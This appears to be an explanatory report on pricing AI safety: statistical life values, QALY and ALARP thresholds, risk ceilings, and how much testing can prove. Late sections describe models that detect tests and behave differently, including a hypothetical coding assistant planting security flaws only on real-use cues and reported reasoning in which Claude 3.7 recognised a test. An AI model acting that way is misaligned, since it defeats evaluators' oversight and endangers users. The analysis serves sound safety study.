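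EPA argued that single dollar figures gave the public "a false sense of precision" because it was uncertain how pollution spreads, how many people it kills at low concentrations and how to value their deaths. The agency particularly criticized a shortcut that assigned the same national average benefit to cutting each ton of pollution, wherever it came from.

Hubbell and Krupnick reply that EPA had published ranges and alternative assumptions for decades, and that the costs to industry are uncertain too. Hubbell once led the EPA group that produced these estimates and so has an interest in the question, but the point about costs is a good one. In the turbine analysis, EPA says that it has probably overestimated the cost per turbine, yet it still gives costs in dollars. It puts the rule's net savings at $34 million to $87 million over eight years, discounting future sums by 3% a year. It gives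 the change in nitrogen oxides, which help form fine particles and ozone, only in tons, so a reader cannot weigh it against the savings. EPA estimates that emissions will be between 41 and 88 tons higher in 2027, and between 15 and 296 tons lower in 2032.

Leaving the value of lives out of a cost-benefit analysis can reverse its result. In September 2026 EPA repealed limits on greenhouse gases from power plants. The limits had also reduced other pollution. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, which Hubbell also helped write, puts the lost health benefits at more than double EPA's estimate of the cost savings. By that estimate, the repeal does more harm than good even before counting damage to the climate.

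An AI developer would make the same mistake if it left deaths out of its budget because it was unsure about the 10% chance of a defect. It would in effect be treating the expected harm as zero, even though it has good reason to reject that figure.

### A repair for the hospital system

Suppose the developer of the triage system can pay for a repair programme that cuts the chance of the hidden defect from 10% to 5%. The defect would kill 100 people over 10 million uses, so expected deaths fall from ten to five. At $10 million per death avoided, the developer should pay at most $50 million for the programme.

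The same calculation can be done for one patient. Before the repair, each use carries a 1-in-1,000,000 risk of death, which is the 10% chance of a defect multiplied by the 1-in-100,000 risk of death if the defect exists. The repair halves that risk, a reduction of 1 in 2,000,000. At $10 million per statistical life, the reduction is worth $5 to each patient, or $50 million over 10 million uses.

The limit changes with the number of uses and with the value of each death:

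| Uses | Expected deaths avoided | Limit at $5 million per death | Limit at $10 million | Limit at $15 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.5 | $2.5 million | $5 million | $7.5 million |
| 10 million | 5 | $25 million | $50 million | $75 million |
| 100 million | 50 | $250 million | $500 million | $750 million |

The number of uses matters more than the dispute over the value of a statistical life. If the programme costs $20 million, the developer should refuse it at 1 million uses and buy it at 10 million or 100 million, under any of the three values. At 10 million uses, the choice of value changes the decision only if the programme costs between $25 million and $75 million. The three values cover much, but not all, of the disagreement among researchers. The limit would be about $7 million with the lowest estimate on EPA's list and about $151 million with the highest.

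The $50 million is an upper limit on spending, and a cheaper programme may be better. Suppose the full programme costs $45 million, while a smaller one costs $15 million and cuts the chance of a defect from 10% to 6%. The smaller one avoids four expected deaths, worth $40 million, for a net gain of $25 million. The full programme costs $30 million more but avoids only one more expected death, so its net gain is $5 million. The developer should therefore choose the smaller one.

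This assumes that the developer counts the whole value of each death, but an organisation may bear only a small part of the cost. HSE puts the cost of a death at work at £2,264,000, of which the employer bears £111,200, or about 5%. The victim and the victim's family bear most of the rest. If the developer also bore 5%, a repair worth $50 million to society would be worth $2.5 million to the developer.

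### Differences in income

People with more money will usually pay more to reduce a risk. If agencies valued each group's safety at what that group would pay, the same danger would count for less when it threatened poorer people. Economists measure the strength of this effect with an income elasticity, *e*:

value for group B = value for group A × (income of B ÷ income of A)^*e*

EPA has used 0.08, 0.40 and 1.0 as possible values of *e* when adjusting for income growth. If the hospital system served patients with half the average income, the repair would be worth about $47 million at the lowest value, $38 million at the middle value and $25 million at the highest.

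EPA avoids this result by applying the same value to people of all incomes. As its scientific advisers recommended, it may raise that value as the whole population gets richer, but it does not lower it for poorer groups. The drawback is that when poorer groups have to pay for the protection themselves, they buy more safety than they would choose, as poorer patients would if they paid for the repair through higher hospital bills. The problem is smaller when the developer pays.

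Another response is to give a dollar more weight when it goes to a poorer person. The White House budget office included such weights when it revised Circular A-4, its guidance on regulatory analysis, under President Biden. The economist Viscusi, who served on the panel that reviewed the draft, considered the weights the most problematic part of the new guidance and wanted the office to abandon them, as he explained in *Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*. An analyst who used the weights together with a single value of life would also be adjusting for income twice, because a single value already counts poorer people's safety at more than they would pay for it.

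Using a single value within each country still leaves differences between countries. Preventing five deaths is worth $71 million at the US Department of Transportation's figure and about £11 million (roughly $15 million) at HSE's, even though the patients face the same danger. One software repair protects patients in every country that uses the system, so the developer can value the benefits in each country at that country's figure and add them up.

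### Risks that people did not choose

Wage studies measure how much extra pay workers accept for taking a dangerous job. A patient in an emergency department does not choose the triage software and may not know it exists. Many people object more strongly to a risk that somebody else imposes on them than to one they choose, so a value taken from wages may be too low for AI.

The evidence only partly supports this worry. EPA lists eight features of a risk that affect how people see it, including whether it is voluntary, whether they can control it and whether it is ordinary or catastrophic. Studies generally find that choice, control and responsibility affect how much people value safety, but they disagree about the size of the effect and even its direction. EPA's scientific advisers therefore supported adjusting the main estimate only for income growth and for deaths that would come years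 later. Analysts can still show how a result changes under other assumptions. In the hospital example, raising the value by half to allow for the lack of choice would raise the limit from $50 million to $75 million.

But a higher value does not fully answer the objection. Someone may feel wronged because nobody asked them, and a larger repair budget doesn't change that. Hospitals could address this complaint more directly by telling patients about the software and letting them ask for a nurse's judgement instead.

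### Harms other than death

A triage system can do a lot of damage without killing anybody. It might leave a patient in pain for hours, expose medical records to a thief or wrongly send somebody home. A budget based only on deaths leaves out these harms, so it will usually be too small.

Some of these harms have official values. HSE puts the cost of a non-fatal injury that keeps someone off work for a week or more at £45,600, about a fiftieth of its figure for a death. If the hidden defect caused fifty such injuries for every death, and the same ratio applied, the expected harm would double and the repair would be worth up to $100 million. The ratio is only a rough guide, because it comes from accidents at work, and a stroke that doctors treat too late can disable someone for life. Health agencies have a finer measure, the quality-adjusted life year, which counts both the length and quality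 of life.

HSE's list covers injuries and ill health but has no entry for lost privacy, fraud or an unjust refusal of care. In principle, analysts could value these as they value small risks of death, by finding out what people would pay to avoid, say, a 1-in-1,000 chance that a stranger reads their medical records. Fraud is easier to price because the stolen money gives a starting point, although that sum leaves out the victim's distress and the time spent putting things right. A wrongful refusal of care is harder to price because it is unfair to the patient as well as harmful to their health, and people may not think of fairness as something to buy.

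A developer can still decide without putting a price on every harm. Suppose the repair costs $60 million and would also keep an expected 100,000 patients' records from being stolen. Avoiding the five deaths is worth $50 million, which leaves $10 million to justify, or $100 per patient. The developer then only has to judge whether keeping one patient's records private is worth at least $100.

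## Limits on cost and limits on risk

The repair programme for the hospital triage system is worth up to $50 million, judged by the value of a statistical life. A health service using its usual test would pay about $7.5 million, while a British safety inspector might require the programme even at $150 million. A regulator that had fixed a maximum level of risk would not consider the price. People call all of these limits thresholds, but the first three limit the cost of safety and the last limits the risk.

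### The price of a healthy year

Health agencies usually count benefits in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health is one QALY, and a year in worse health is a fraction of one. Suppose a patient can expect ten years at a quality of 0.6, which is 6 QALYs, and a new treatment would raise this to 12 years at 0.75, which is 9. The treatment gains 3 QALYs. An agency can then compare a drug that prolongs life with an operation that relieves pain, using the cost-effectiveness ratio:

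cost-effectiveness ratio = extra cost of the new treatment ÷ extra QALYs it produces

If this treatment costs £75,000 more than the old one, its ratio is £25,000 per QALY. The agency pays for it if the ratio is below the cost-effectiveness threshold.

In Britain, NICE, the agency that judges which medicines the National Health Service (NHS) should fund, uses a range of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. The range was £20,000 to £30,000 until 1 April 2026, and the increase was the first in 20 years, according to OHE's *NICE’s new cost-effectiveness threshold*. DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) explains how the old range worked. A medicine was supposed to cost less than £20,000 per QALY. Between £20,000 and £30,000, NICE also considered matters such as how uncertain the evidence was, and above £30,000 it did not regard a medicine as cost-effective. Committees have some discretion to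 go beyond the range, and for very rare diseases NICE can accept £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY.

The repair programme for the triage system is expected to prevent five deaths. If each patient saved lives 30 more years in full health, the programme gains 150 QALYs. At an illustrative $50,000 per QALY, slightly above the top of NICE's range, that gain is worth $7.5 million. This estimate leaves out injuries and does not discount future years.

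The result depends heavily on the patients' ages. If they had only ten healthy years left, the programme would gain 50 QALYs and be worth $2.5 million. It would still be worth $50 million under a single value of a statistical life.

### What a threshold stands for

A threshold of £30,000 per QALY could mean that the public is willing to pay £30,000 for another healthy year. In that case the NHS should buy every treatment that costs less than that per QALY, and the government should enlarge the NHS budget if necessary.

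A limit of £30,000 per QALY could also mean that £30,000 spent on other care would produce one healthy year. With a fixed budget, the money for a new medicine has to come from other patients' care. Suppose that care could produce a healthy year for £15,000. For every healthy year that patients gained from a medicine at £30,000 per QALY, other patients would lose two. The medicine would be a bad purchase even if every taxpayer thought a healthy year was worth £30,000.

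The recent rise fits neither meaning very well. Occam Research's *The £25,000 to £35,000 Answer* traces it to a trade deal in which Britain avoided American tariffs on its medicines, and criticises the lack of any review of what the NHS would give up. NICE says the new range is meant to support the life sciences sector and the wider economy, and expects it to add three to five recommendations a year to the current 70 or so. The new figures may still be reasonable, but they are a political settlement and don't measure the value of a healthy year.

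An AI developer faces the same ambiguity. A safety team with a fixed $10 million should compare each project with the best project it would have to drop to fund it. The board that decides whether the team gets $10 million or $50 million should ask what the extra safety is worth.

### Gross disproportion

British safety law puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which engineers usually call "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The courts take the meaning from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case. Under that judgment, an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a precaution only by showing that these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

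Under the *Edwards* test, a company must take a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for the regulator's own staff, contrasts this with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which recommends a measure only if its benefits exceed its costs. It would clearly be disproportionate to spend £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees, but not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

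The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. Suppose nobody can say how much a repair to an AI system would reduce the risk. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the developer doesn't have to pay for the repair, because the case for it is unproven. The *Edwards* test requires the developer to make the repair unless it can show that the repair isn't justified, which is hard to do without knowing how much the risk would fall.

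Safety engineers often express the test as a formula. In UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views held by an association of pipeline operators, a company may refuse a measure if:

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

HSE has no fixed method for choosing the factor. Its nuclear inspectors start from figures that HSE gave to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. According to UKOPA slides (2006), the factor is rarely above about 30. The factor rises with the risk because, under the *Edwards* judgment, cost should get less weight when the risk is greater (quoted in UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP*, 2020).

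Most decisions are made without this formula. Inspectors usually ask whether a company follows recognised good practice, and HSE does not let a company use cost-benefit analysis to justify falling short of it. A new technology may have no established good practice, in which case the company has to compare risk and cost directly. If one AI developer tested its models far more thoroughly than its competitors, HSE's approach would not require the others to match it until the regulator had judged the extra testing to be good practice.

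The test can require measures that cost much more than they are worth, a drawback that *ALARP—What does it really mean?* tries to resolve. With a factor of 3 and a value of $10 million per death avoided, a company may have to spend $30 million to avoid one death. If the same money could have avoided three deaths elsewhere, the rule results in two more deaths.

But a company that refuses a repair will not usually spend the money on saving other people. It also produces the estimates, and has a reason to exaggerate the cost and play down the benefit. A factor of 2 or 3 seems a sensible margin against both problems, but it would take much more than these to justify a factor of 30.

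### A twentyfold difference

The table applies the three cost tests to the same repair programme.

| Test | Calculation | Highest acceptable cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness threshold | 150 QALYs × $50,000 | $7.5 million |
| Value of a statistical life | 5 deaths × $10 million | $50 million |
| Gross disproportion | 3 × $50 million | $150 million |

The highest limit is 20 times the lowest. Most of the gap comes from the value placed on a life. If $10 million is the value of 30 healthy years, each year is worth about $333,000, or 6.7 times the $50,000 per year in the health agency's test. The disproportion factor then triples the limit.

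The right test depends on who is paying and what else the money could buy. Suppose the programme costs $20 million and a health service would have to pay for it from a fixed budget. If other care produces a QALY for every $50,000, the same money would gain 400 QALYs there, compared with 150 from the programme, so the health service should refuse to fund the programme.

If the developer is paying, those 400 QALYs are irrelevant, because the money it saves will go to its shareholders or its next product. The value of a statistical life is then a better guide to whether the repair is worth its cost to society, and by that measure it is clearly worth $20 million but not $100 million. A regulator might still apply the principle of gross disproportion and require the repair at $100 million, on the grounds that the developer is exposing patients to a danger they did not choose and should carry the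 burden of proof, which is the proper use of that principle.

The $150 million limit is uncertain because it depends on the factor chosen and the value assigned to a death. HSE's rule of thumb might give a factor of 2, and so a limit of $100 million, because patients are members of the public and each use of the system carries only a 1-in-1,000,000 risk of death. But one defect could kill 100 people, and HSE also considers the severity of major accidents. A factor of 10 would raise the limit to $500 million. With HSE's lower value for a death, the five deaths come to roughly $15 million, and a factor of 3 would give a limit of only $45 million.

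### A ceiling for aircraft

A risk ceiling sets the highest acceptable probability of harm, regardless of the cost of achieving it. The best-known example is the aviation standard of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A catastrophic failure is one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, according to a summary by the training company Sassofia (2023).

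The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where the number came from. The reasoning started from past accidents and attributed about 10% of them to the aircraft's own systems, which gave four such accidents per 10 million flight hours. Regulators wanted to improve on this and chose a target of less than one. They then assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 different failures that could cause a fatal accident, and divided the target equally among them:

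1 in 10 million per hour ÷ 100 failures = 1 in 1 billion per hour for each failure

The limit of one failure per billion flight hours therefore applies to each type of failure, and the risk for a whole aircraft may be 100 times as high. Suppose a fleet of one model flies 60 million hours in total. A type of failure at the limit would be expected to occur 0.06 times. This fits European guidance, summarised by Sassofia (2024), which describes such a failure as so unlikely that nobody expects it in the entire life of the fleet. But 100 such types of failure would together be expected to cause about six accidents.

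The target in this derivation came from the accident record and a wish to improve on it, and nobody asked what a safer aircraft would cost. This approach was possible because aviation already had an accident record.

### Ceilings for AI

The AI Futures Project suggests limiting each company that builds the most advanced AI to about 1% existential risk per month, meaning the risk that humans permanently lose control and possibly go extinct. The number comes from the worked example that also supplied figures for Gan's model of compute shares. In that example, an 18-month takeoff at full speed carries a 75% risk of an AI takeover. The group supposes that careful regulation could reduce this risk to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.

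Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If each company-month carries a 1% risk, the chance of getting through them all is 0.99^54, or about 58%, so the total risk is about 42%, close to the 40% target. The result is sensitive to the number of months, which regulation would probably increase. If the period lasted 30 months, a 1% ceiling would allow a total risk of about 60%, and keeping to 40% would require a ceiling of about 0.57%. More companies would have the same effect.

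The group calls its threshold "enormously high" compared with aviation's. A month has about 730 hours, so 1% a month is roughly 1 in 73,000 per hour. That is about 14,000 times the limit for a single aircraft failure, and the outcome would be far worse. The 40% is the group's guess at what one country could achieve without falling behind, so the ceiling reflects what might be feasible and is little guide to what people should accept.

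Under the proposal, outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. Companies could choose how to comply, for instance by using safer algorithms that need ten times as much compute, which a rule about compute shares would not reward. The group warns that companies would put pressure on the assessors, that a hostile government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked, and that a limit on near-term risk might do little for long-term research. The assessors would also need to tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk, which tests may not let them do.

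In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court.

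These limits resemble a risk ceiling, but they specify only how large the harm must be, with no maximum probability. A judge would therefore have to decide how likely a disaster must be to count as "foreseeable and imminent". A model certain to kill 40 people would fall below the casualty limit, while one with a smaller chance of killing 60 might exceed it. The government could not use this bill to block the hospital system, even though it could kill 100 people, because an ordinary medical defect is not on the list of causes.

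Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill might make a dangerous model harder to stop than under current law. The burden of proof supports this criticism, because the draft would make the government justify stopping a company, whereas under *Edwards* the company must justify leaving a precaution out. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part about which state laws the bill would override.

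### Promising a ceiling and a deadline

A company under a risk ceiling has to wait if safety research goes badly. A government that fears a foreign rival will also want to limit the wait. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies when a regulator can guarantee both limits. Its mathematical model is much like Gan's earlier one on the division of compute, with the same 18-month period at full speed and the same 75% chance of catastrophe.

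The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe strikes if one has not happened already. Its ceiling is 0.0492, or about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Under the deadline, no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, so the whole period can last at most 30 months.

Gan first calculates the minimum time safety research would need. Without any safety knowledge, merely operating the most capable model would create a hazard 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve the hazard 5.8 times to bring it down to the ceiling. Even if all compute goes to safety, each halving takes just under three months in the main example. The work therefore takes at least 17.2 months, which fits within 30. If safety research were half as productive, it would take 34.4 months, and no policy could keep both promises. For any policy to work, productivity must be at least 17.2 ÷ 30,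 or 57%, of the main example's.

Gan then describes a policy that does work if productivity is at least 69% of the main example's:

1. For 12 months, all compute goes to safety research and capability stands still.
2. Development then follows its original path, exactly a year late. Compute has quadrupled in the meantime, so capability research can advance at the old pace with a quarter of its original share, which is an eighth of all compute instead of half.
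3. All the compute left over goes to safety research until the period ends.

At 69% productivity, this policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%. Customers get nothing for 30 months, so they lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years. Gan does not know whether any policy can keep both promises when productivity is between 57% and 69%.

Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces this kind of hazard, so a regulator who promised both a risk ceiling and a deadline today couldn't know whether it could keep both. If it kept the ceiling and gave up the deadline, the delay in Gan's simulation would be 25 months if safety research were half as productive as in the main example, and 52 months if it were a quarter as productive. The policy also relies on early safety findings protecting later models. If half of that knowledge became useless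 as capability rose, the policy would need safety research to be more productive than in the main example.

A monthly ceiling on the hazard can also allow a high total risk. A hazard at the ceiling of 0.0492 for 30 months adds up to about 1.48, which gives a total risk of 1 − e^(−1.48), or about 77%. This is slightly more than the 75% risk with no regulation. The risk under Gan's simulated policies is much lower because their hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of the period. A limit on total risk would be a more meaningful guarantee, though just as hard to combine with a deadline.

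### Combining a ceiling with a cost test

Suppose a regulator allows the hospital system a risk of at most 1 death per 10 million uses. The current risk is 1 in 1 million, so the developer has to cut the chance of a defect from 10% to 1%. That would avoid nine expected deaths, worth $90 million. If the reduction costs $5 million, the limit is well worth imposing. But if it costs $400 million, more than the system's entire $300 million benefit, the developer will withdraw the system. Patients then lose a system whose benefits, at the current risk, exceeded its expected harm by $200 million.

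A loose ceiling can instead require too little spending. If the regulator allows 1 death per 500,000 uses, the system already complies, and the developer can skip a $1 million repair that would avoid five deaths. A ceiling per use also doesn't limit total deaths. With 100 million uses instead of 10 million, the system would still comply but cause ten times as many expected deaths.

Cost tests can leave a very large risk in place. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of a defect, so that its expected harm is 50 deaths, or $500 million at $10 million per death. The only available repair costs $20 million and avoids one death, so it isn't worth buying. A developer that considered only the repair would then release the system, even though its expected harm exceeds its benefit by $200 million. The developer also has to compare releasing the system with withholding it.

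British safety regulation deals with this by combining the two kinds of limit. The slides from UKOPA divide risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. Above the upper boundary, a company cannot use the cost of reducing a risk to justify it. In the tolerable region, it must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit. If a regulator set the boundaries for the triage system at 1 death per 500,000 uses and 1 per 10 million, the current risk of 1 in 1 million would be tolerable. The developer could release the system after paying for the $1 million repair, and could refuse the $400 million one.

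## What tests can show and what the evidence costs

A regulator that limits the hospital triage system to 1 death per 10 million uses also has to check that the system complies. One way is to run it on past emergencies and count the fatal mistakes. A test can only rule out mistakes common enough to turn up in it, so the developer has to buy more cases to test for rarer mistakes.

### The rule of three

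Suppose a system fails on each case with probability *p*, and one failure does not make another more likely. The chance of *n* cases in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A developer who has seen *n* clean cases can ask how high *p* could be before such a run had only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

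*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* cases without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

The hidden defect in the triage system would kill 1 patient in 100,000. Ruling out a rate that high takes about 300,000 cases with no such death. If each recorded case costs $20 to obtain and check, the test costs $6 million.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Cost at $20 per case |
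|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $60,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $600,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $6 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $60 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | $600 million |

Higher confidence is fairly cheap compared with ruling out a failure rate ten times lower, which always costs ten times as much. For 99% confidence the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6, and for 99.9% it becomes 6.9, so the $6 million test would cost $9.2 million or $13.8 million.

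A system also has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate is 1 death in 300,000, three times better than required, it has only a 37% chance of completing 300,000 cases without a failure. After one failure, the developer would need about 474,000 cases in total to support the same claim.

Testing to the regulator's limit of 1 in 10 million, the last row of the table, would cost twice the system's total benefit and require three times as many cases as the system will ever have patients. If the regulator accepted that the hidden defect is the only one possible and has a 10% chance of existing, 300,000 clean cases would reduce that chance to about 0.6%. The average risk would then be about 1 death in 18 million uses, which is within the limit. Trustworthy knowledge about how the system can fail would therefore reduce the testing needed by 99%.

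### One failure in a billion hours

Under the rule of three, a system must run for 3 billion hours without a failure to show that it meets the aviation standard of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. That is about 342,000 years, or 342 years with a thousand copies running at once.

In 1993, Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing could demonstrate failure rates this low in software. Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by asking what an observer should expect after a run without failures. Someone who starts with no strong opinion and sees a program run for 1,000 hours without a failure should give it only about an even chance of running another 1,000 without one.

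Engineers therefore combine tests with other evidence. They can examine a program's design and sometimes prove mathematically that it cannot do certain things. This works best for small, simple programs. It is much harder for an AI model, because its behaviour comes from training rather than rules someone wrote.

Independent safeguards can also reduce the testing needed. Suppose a nurse checks every ranking and misses 1 fatal mistake in 100. If the system makes such mistakes in 1 case in 100,000, and the nurse's lapses are independent of the system's, both fail together in 1 case in 10 million. Two affordable studies could then support a claim that would otherwise need 30 million cases. But a patient with unusual symptoms may mislead both, and a nurse who has learned to trust the software may stop checking carefully. If the nurse misses half the mistakes, the combined rate is 1 in 200,000.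 Butler and Finelli argued that, with backup programs, showing that two programs fail independently at very low rates takes about as much testing as showing that the pair is safe.

The remaining source of evidence is operating history, which accumulates at no extra cost per case. The rule of three applies to it too, so a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would take 1,000 years to reach 3 billion hours. Passengers or patients also bear the risk while the history accumulates. If the triage system has the defect, the first 300,000 patients provide the same evidence as the $6 million test, but about three of them die as a result of the defect.

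### What a clean red-team result proves

AI companies often test a model by trying to provoke harmful answers, which they call red-teaming. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a result with no harmful answers should change anyone's mind. The paper, from July 2026, compares two possibilities. Either the model gives harmful answers at a rate *p*, or it does so at a lower, acceptable rate *r* × *p*. A clean run is likelier at the lower rate, so it reduces the odds that the higher rate is the true one. To cut those odds to a fraction τ of what they were, the tester needs about this many prompts:

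*n* ≥ −ln τ ÷ [*p* × (1 − *r*)]

If the acceptable model never gives a harmful answer, *r* is zero, and a τ of 1/20 gives the rule of three again. If the acceptable model gives harmful answers half as often as the dangerous one, the tester needs twice as many prompts, because the two models are harder to tell apart.

The right τ depends on the stakes:

τ = 1 ÷ (*L* × *O*)

Here *L* is how many times worse it is to release a dangerous model than to delay an acceptable one, and *O* is the odds of danger before the test. If a dangerous release is 100 times worse and the odds are even, τ is 0.01. If *r* is one half, the tester needs about 900 prompts to test for a harm that occurs in 1 answer in 100, and about 92,000 for one that occurs in 1 in 10,000.

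Kaur compares these requirements with eight public test sets, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. Most are large enough to provide useful evidence about harms that occur in 1% of answers, but much too small for rarer ones. A model that gives harmful answers to 1 prompt in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of a perfect score on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts. If the acceptable rate is half that, a perfect score lowers the chance that the model is dangerous only from 50% to about 44%. The harm rates are assumptions, since few companies publish real ones, but the test sets are so far below the size needed for rare harms that better estimates would probably not close the gap.

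Skilled attackers can provide stronger evidence with far fewer attempts. If a red team's attacks succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign cuts the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of nine. Getting the same reduction from ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 of them for a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000. If the red team's attacks instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, a failed campaign would cut the odds by only a third. So even when a red team has a high success rate against dangerous models, its failure is informative only if it usually fails against acceptable ones.

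To measure the 90%, the team has to practise on a model it knows is dangerous. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the results. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert tries a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the answers to the earlier ones.

### Why real use differs

The rule of three assumes that test cases are a fair sample of real ones. Suppose the developer's 300,000 hospital records include no children, who make up 5% of patients, and the system makes a fatal mistake with 1 child in 1,000. The test finds no fatal mistakes, and the system then kills 500 children over 10 million uses. Testing on more adult records would not reveal the problem.

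Public AI tests may have this weakness. Kaur compared two test sets, AdvBench and one other, with 9,089 requests that people had sent to chatbots. The test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. This suggests that the tests reveal little about everyday use. It is only weak evidence that they miss real attacks, because prompts that imitate attackers should differ from ordinary questions.

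Similar cases also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If the records come in batches of 25 from the same ward, and cases in a batch have a correlation of 0.1, a standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4. The 300,000 records then provide as much information as about 88,000 independent ones, and making up the difference would raise the cost of the test from $6 million to about $20 million.

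Chatbots are also hard to test because they can answer the same prompt differently each time. A prompt that produces a harmful answer 1% of the time has a 3% chance of doing so at least once in three tries and a 63% chance in a hundred. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) gave two small models the same 90 prompts. Their safety scores were nearly equal with three tries per prompt, at 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1, but with a hundred tries one failed 7.8% of the time and the other 19.5%.

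Repetition alone probably doesn't explain these results, because three tries per prompt should give about the same average failure rate as a hundred, only less precisely. The two scores also may not be fully comparable, since scoring the second model's hundred tries by the first method's point system would give about 0.88, well below 0.978. Most of the first model's failures were incoherent answers, and counting only harmful answers changes the rates to 1.3% and 5.4%. The experiment is better evidence that some prompts occasionally produce failures than that ordinary tests badly misestimate the average failure rate.

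An adversary makes average rates much less useful. A phrase that fools the triage system might appear in none of the 300,000 records. Once somebody posts online that it moves patients up the queue, it could appear every day.

Updates make the evidence out of date. If the developer changes the triage system every month and buys 300,000 new records each time, testing costs $72 million a year. It could reuse the old records, but engineers who keep correcting mistakes on them gradually fit the system to those records, so a test with no errors becomes weaker evidence. After a small change, the developer may be justified in relying on most of the old evidence, but somebody has to judge how small the change is.

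### Models that behave differently under test

Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that could detect an emissions test and switch to a cleaner mode until it ended. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue that AI tests should account for the possibility that a model could also detect a test and change its behaviour. Like the cars, the model would not need consciousness or real desires to do this.

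In one analysis, a company runs a coding assistant through 1,000 tests, releases it only if the tests find no security flaws, and then uses it 10,000 times. The assistant has a 50% chance of being misaligned, which here means that it tends to plant such flaws in the code it writes.

If a misaligned assistant planted flaws at random in 1% of its work, finding only secure code in 1,000 tests would lower the chance that the assistant was misaligned from 50% to less than 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant could always recognise a test, it could write secure code in all 1,000 and plant flaws afterwards. The same result would then leave the chance at 50%.

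Tests work better if the assistant can't tell them from real use. An assistant trying to plant flaws would then do best to plant them in about 1 task in 1,000, which gives it a 37% chance of passing and leads to about ten flaws in real use. Running 10,000 tests instead would reduce this to about one flaw, because the assistant would have to plant them less often to keep the same chance of passing.

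Making most tests realistic may not be enough. Suppose 1% of real tasks contain something that no test could, such as a reply from a customer's live computer system. If the assistant plants flaws only when it sees such a sign, it would pass every test, however many the company runs, and still plant about 100 flaws in 10,000 uses.

These models are deliberately simple and don't show how many real systems behave this way, but the possibility is no longer only theoretical. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce written reasoning in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 considered giving wrong answers to a biology test, recognised that this might be a test of its behaviour, and answered correctly. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

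### The price of a trustworthy answer

Running a model many times is usually cheap. Broadwater estimates that generating 50 answers to each of 225 prompts and having another AI model grade them would cost $0.95. At that price, 300,000 graded answers would cost about $25. Testing agents cost roughly 21 cents per task in *Risky-Bench*, and at that price 300,000 tasks would cost about $64,000.

The hospital test costs $6 million because each case needs a real medical record and someone competent to judge whether the ranking was safe. Broadwater's grader was a small, cheap model, and only 100 of its more than 72,000 judgements were checked by hand. That may be good enough for comparing two chatbots, but a regulator deciding whether software would let 1 patient in 100,000 die would want a more reliable grader, because even a very low error rate would produce more mistakes than there are deaths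 to find.

For the most capable models, good test tasks are also scarce. In June 2026, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities and said it would have to develop more hard tasks to do so. These tasks tested ability, but even a safety test of the same size with no failures would rule out only failure rates above about 8%.

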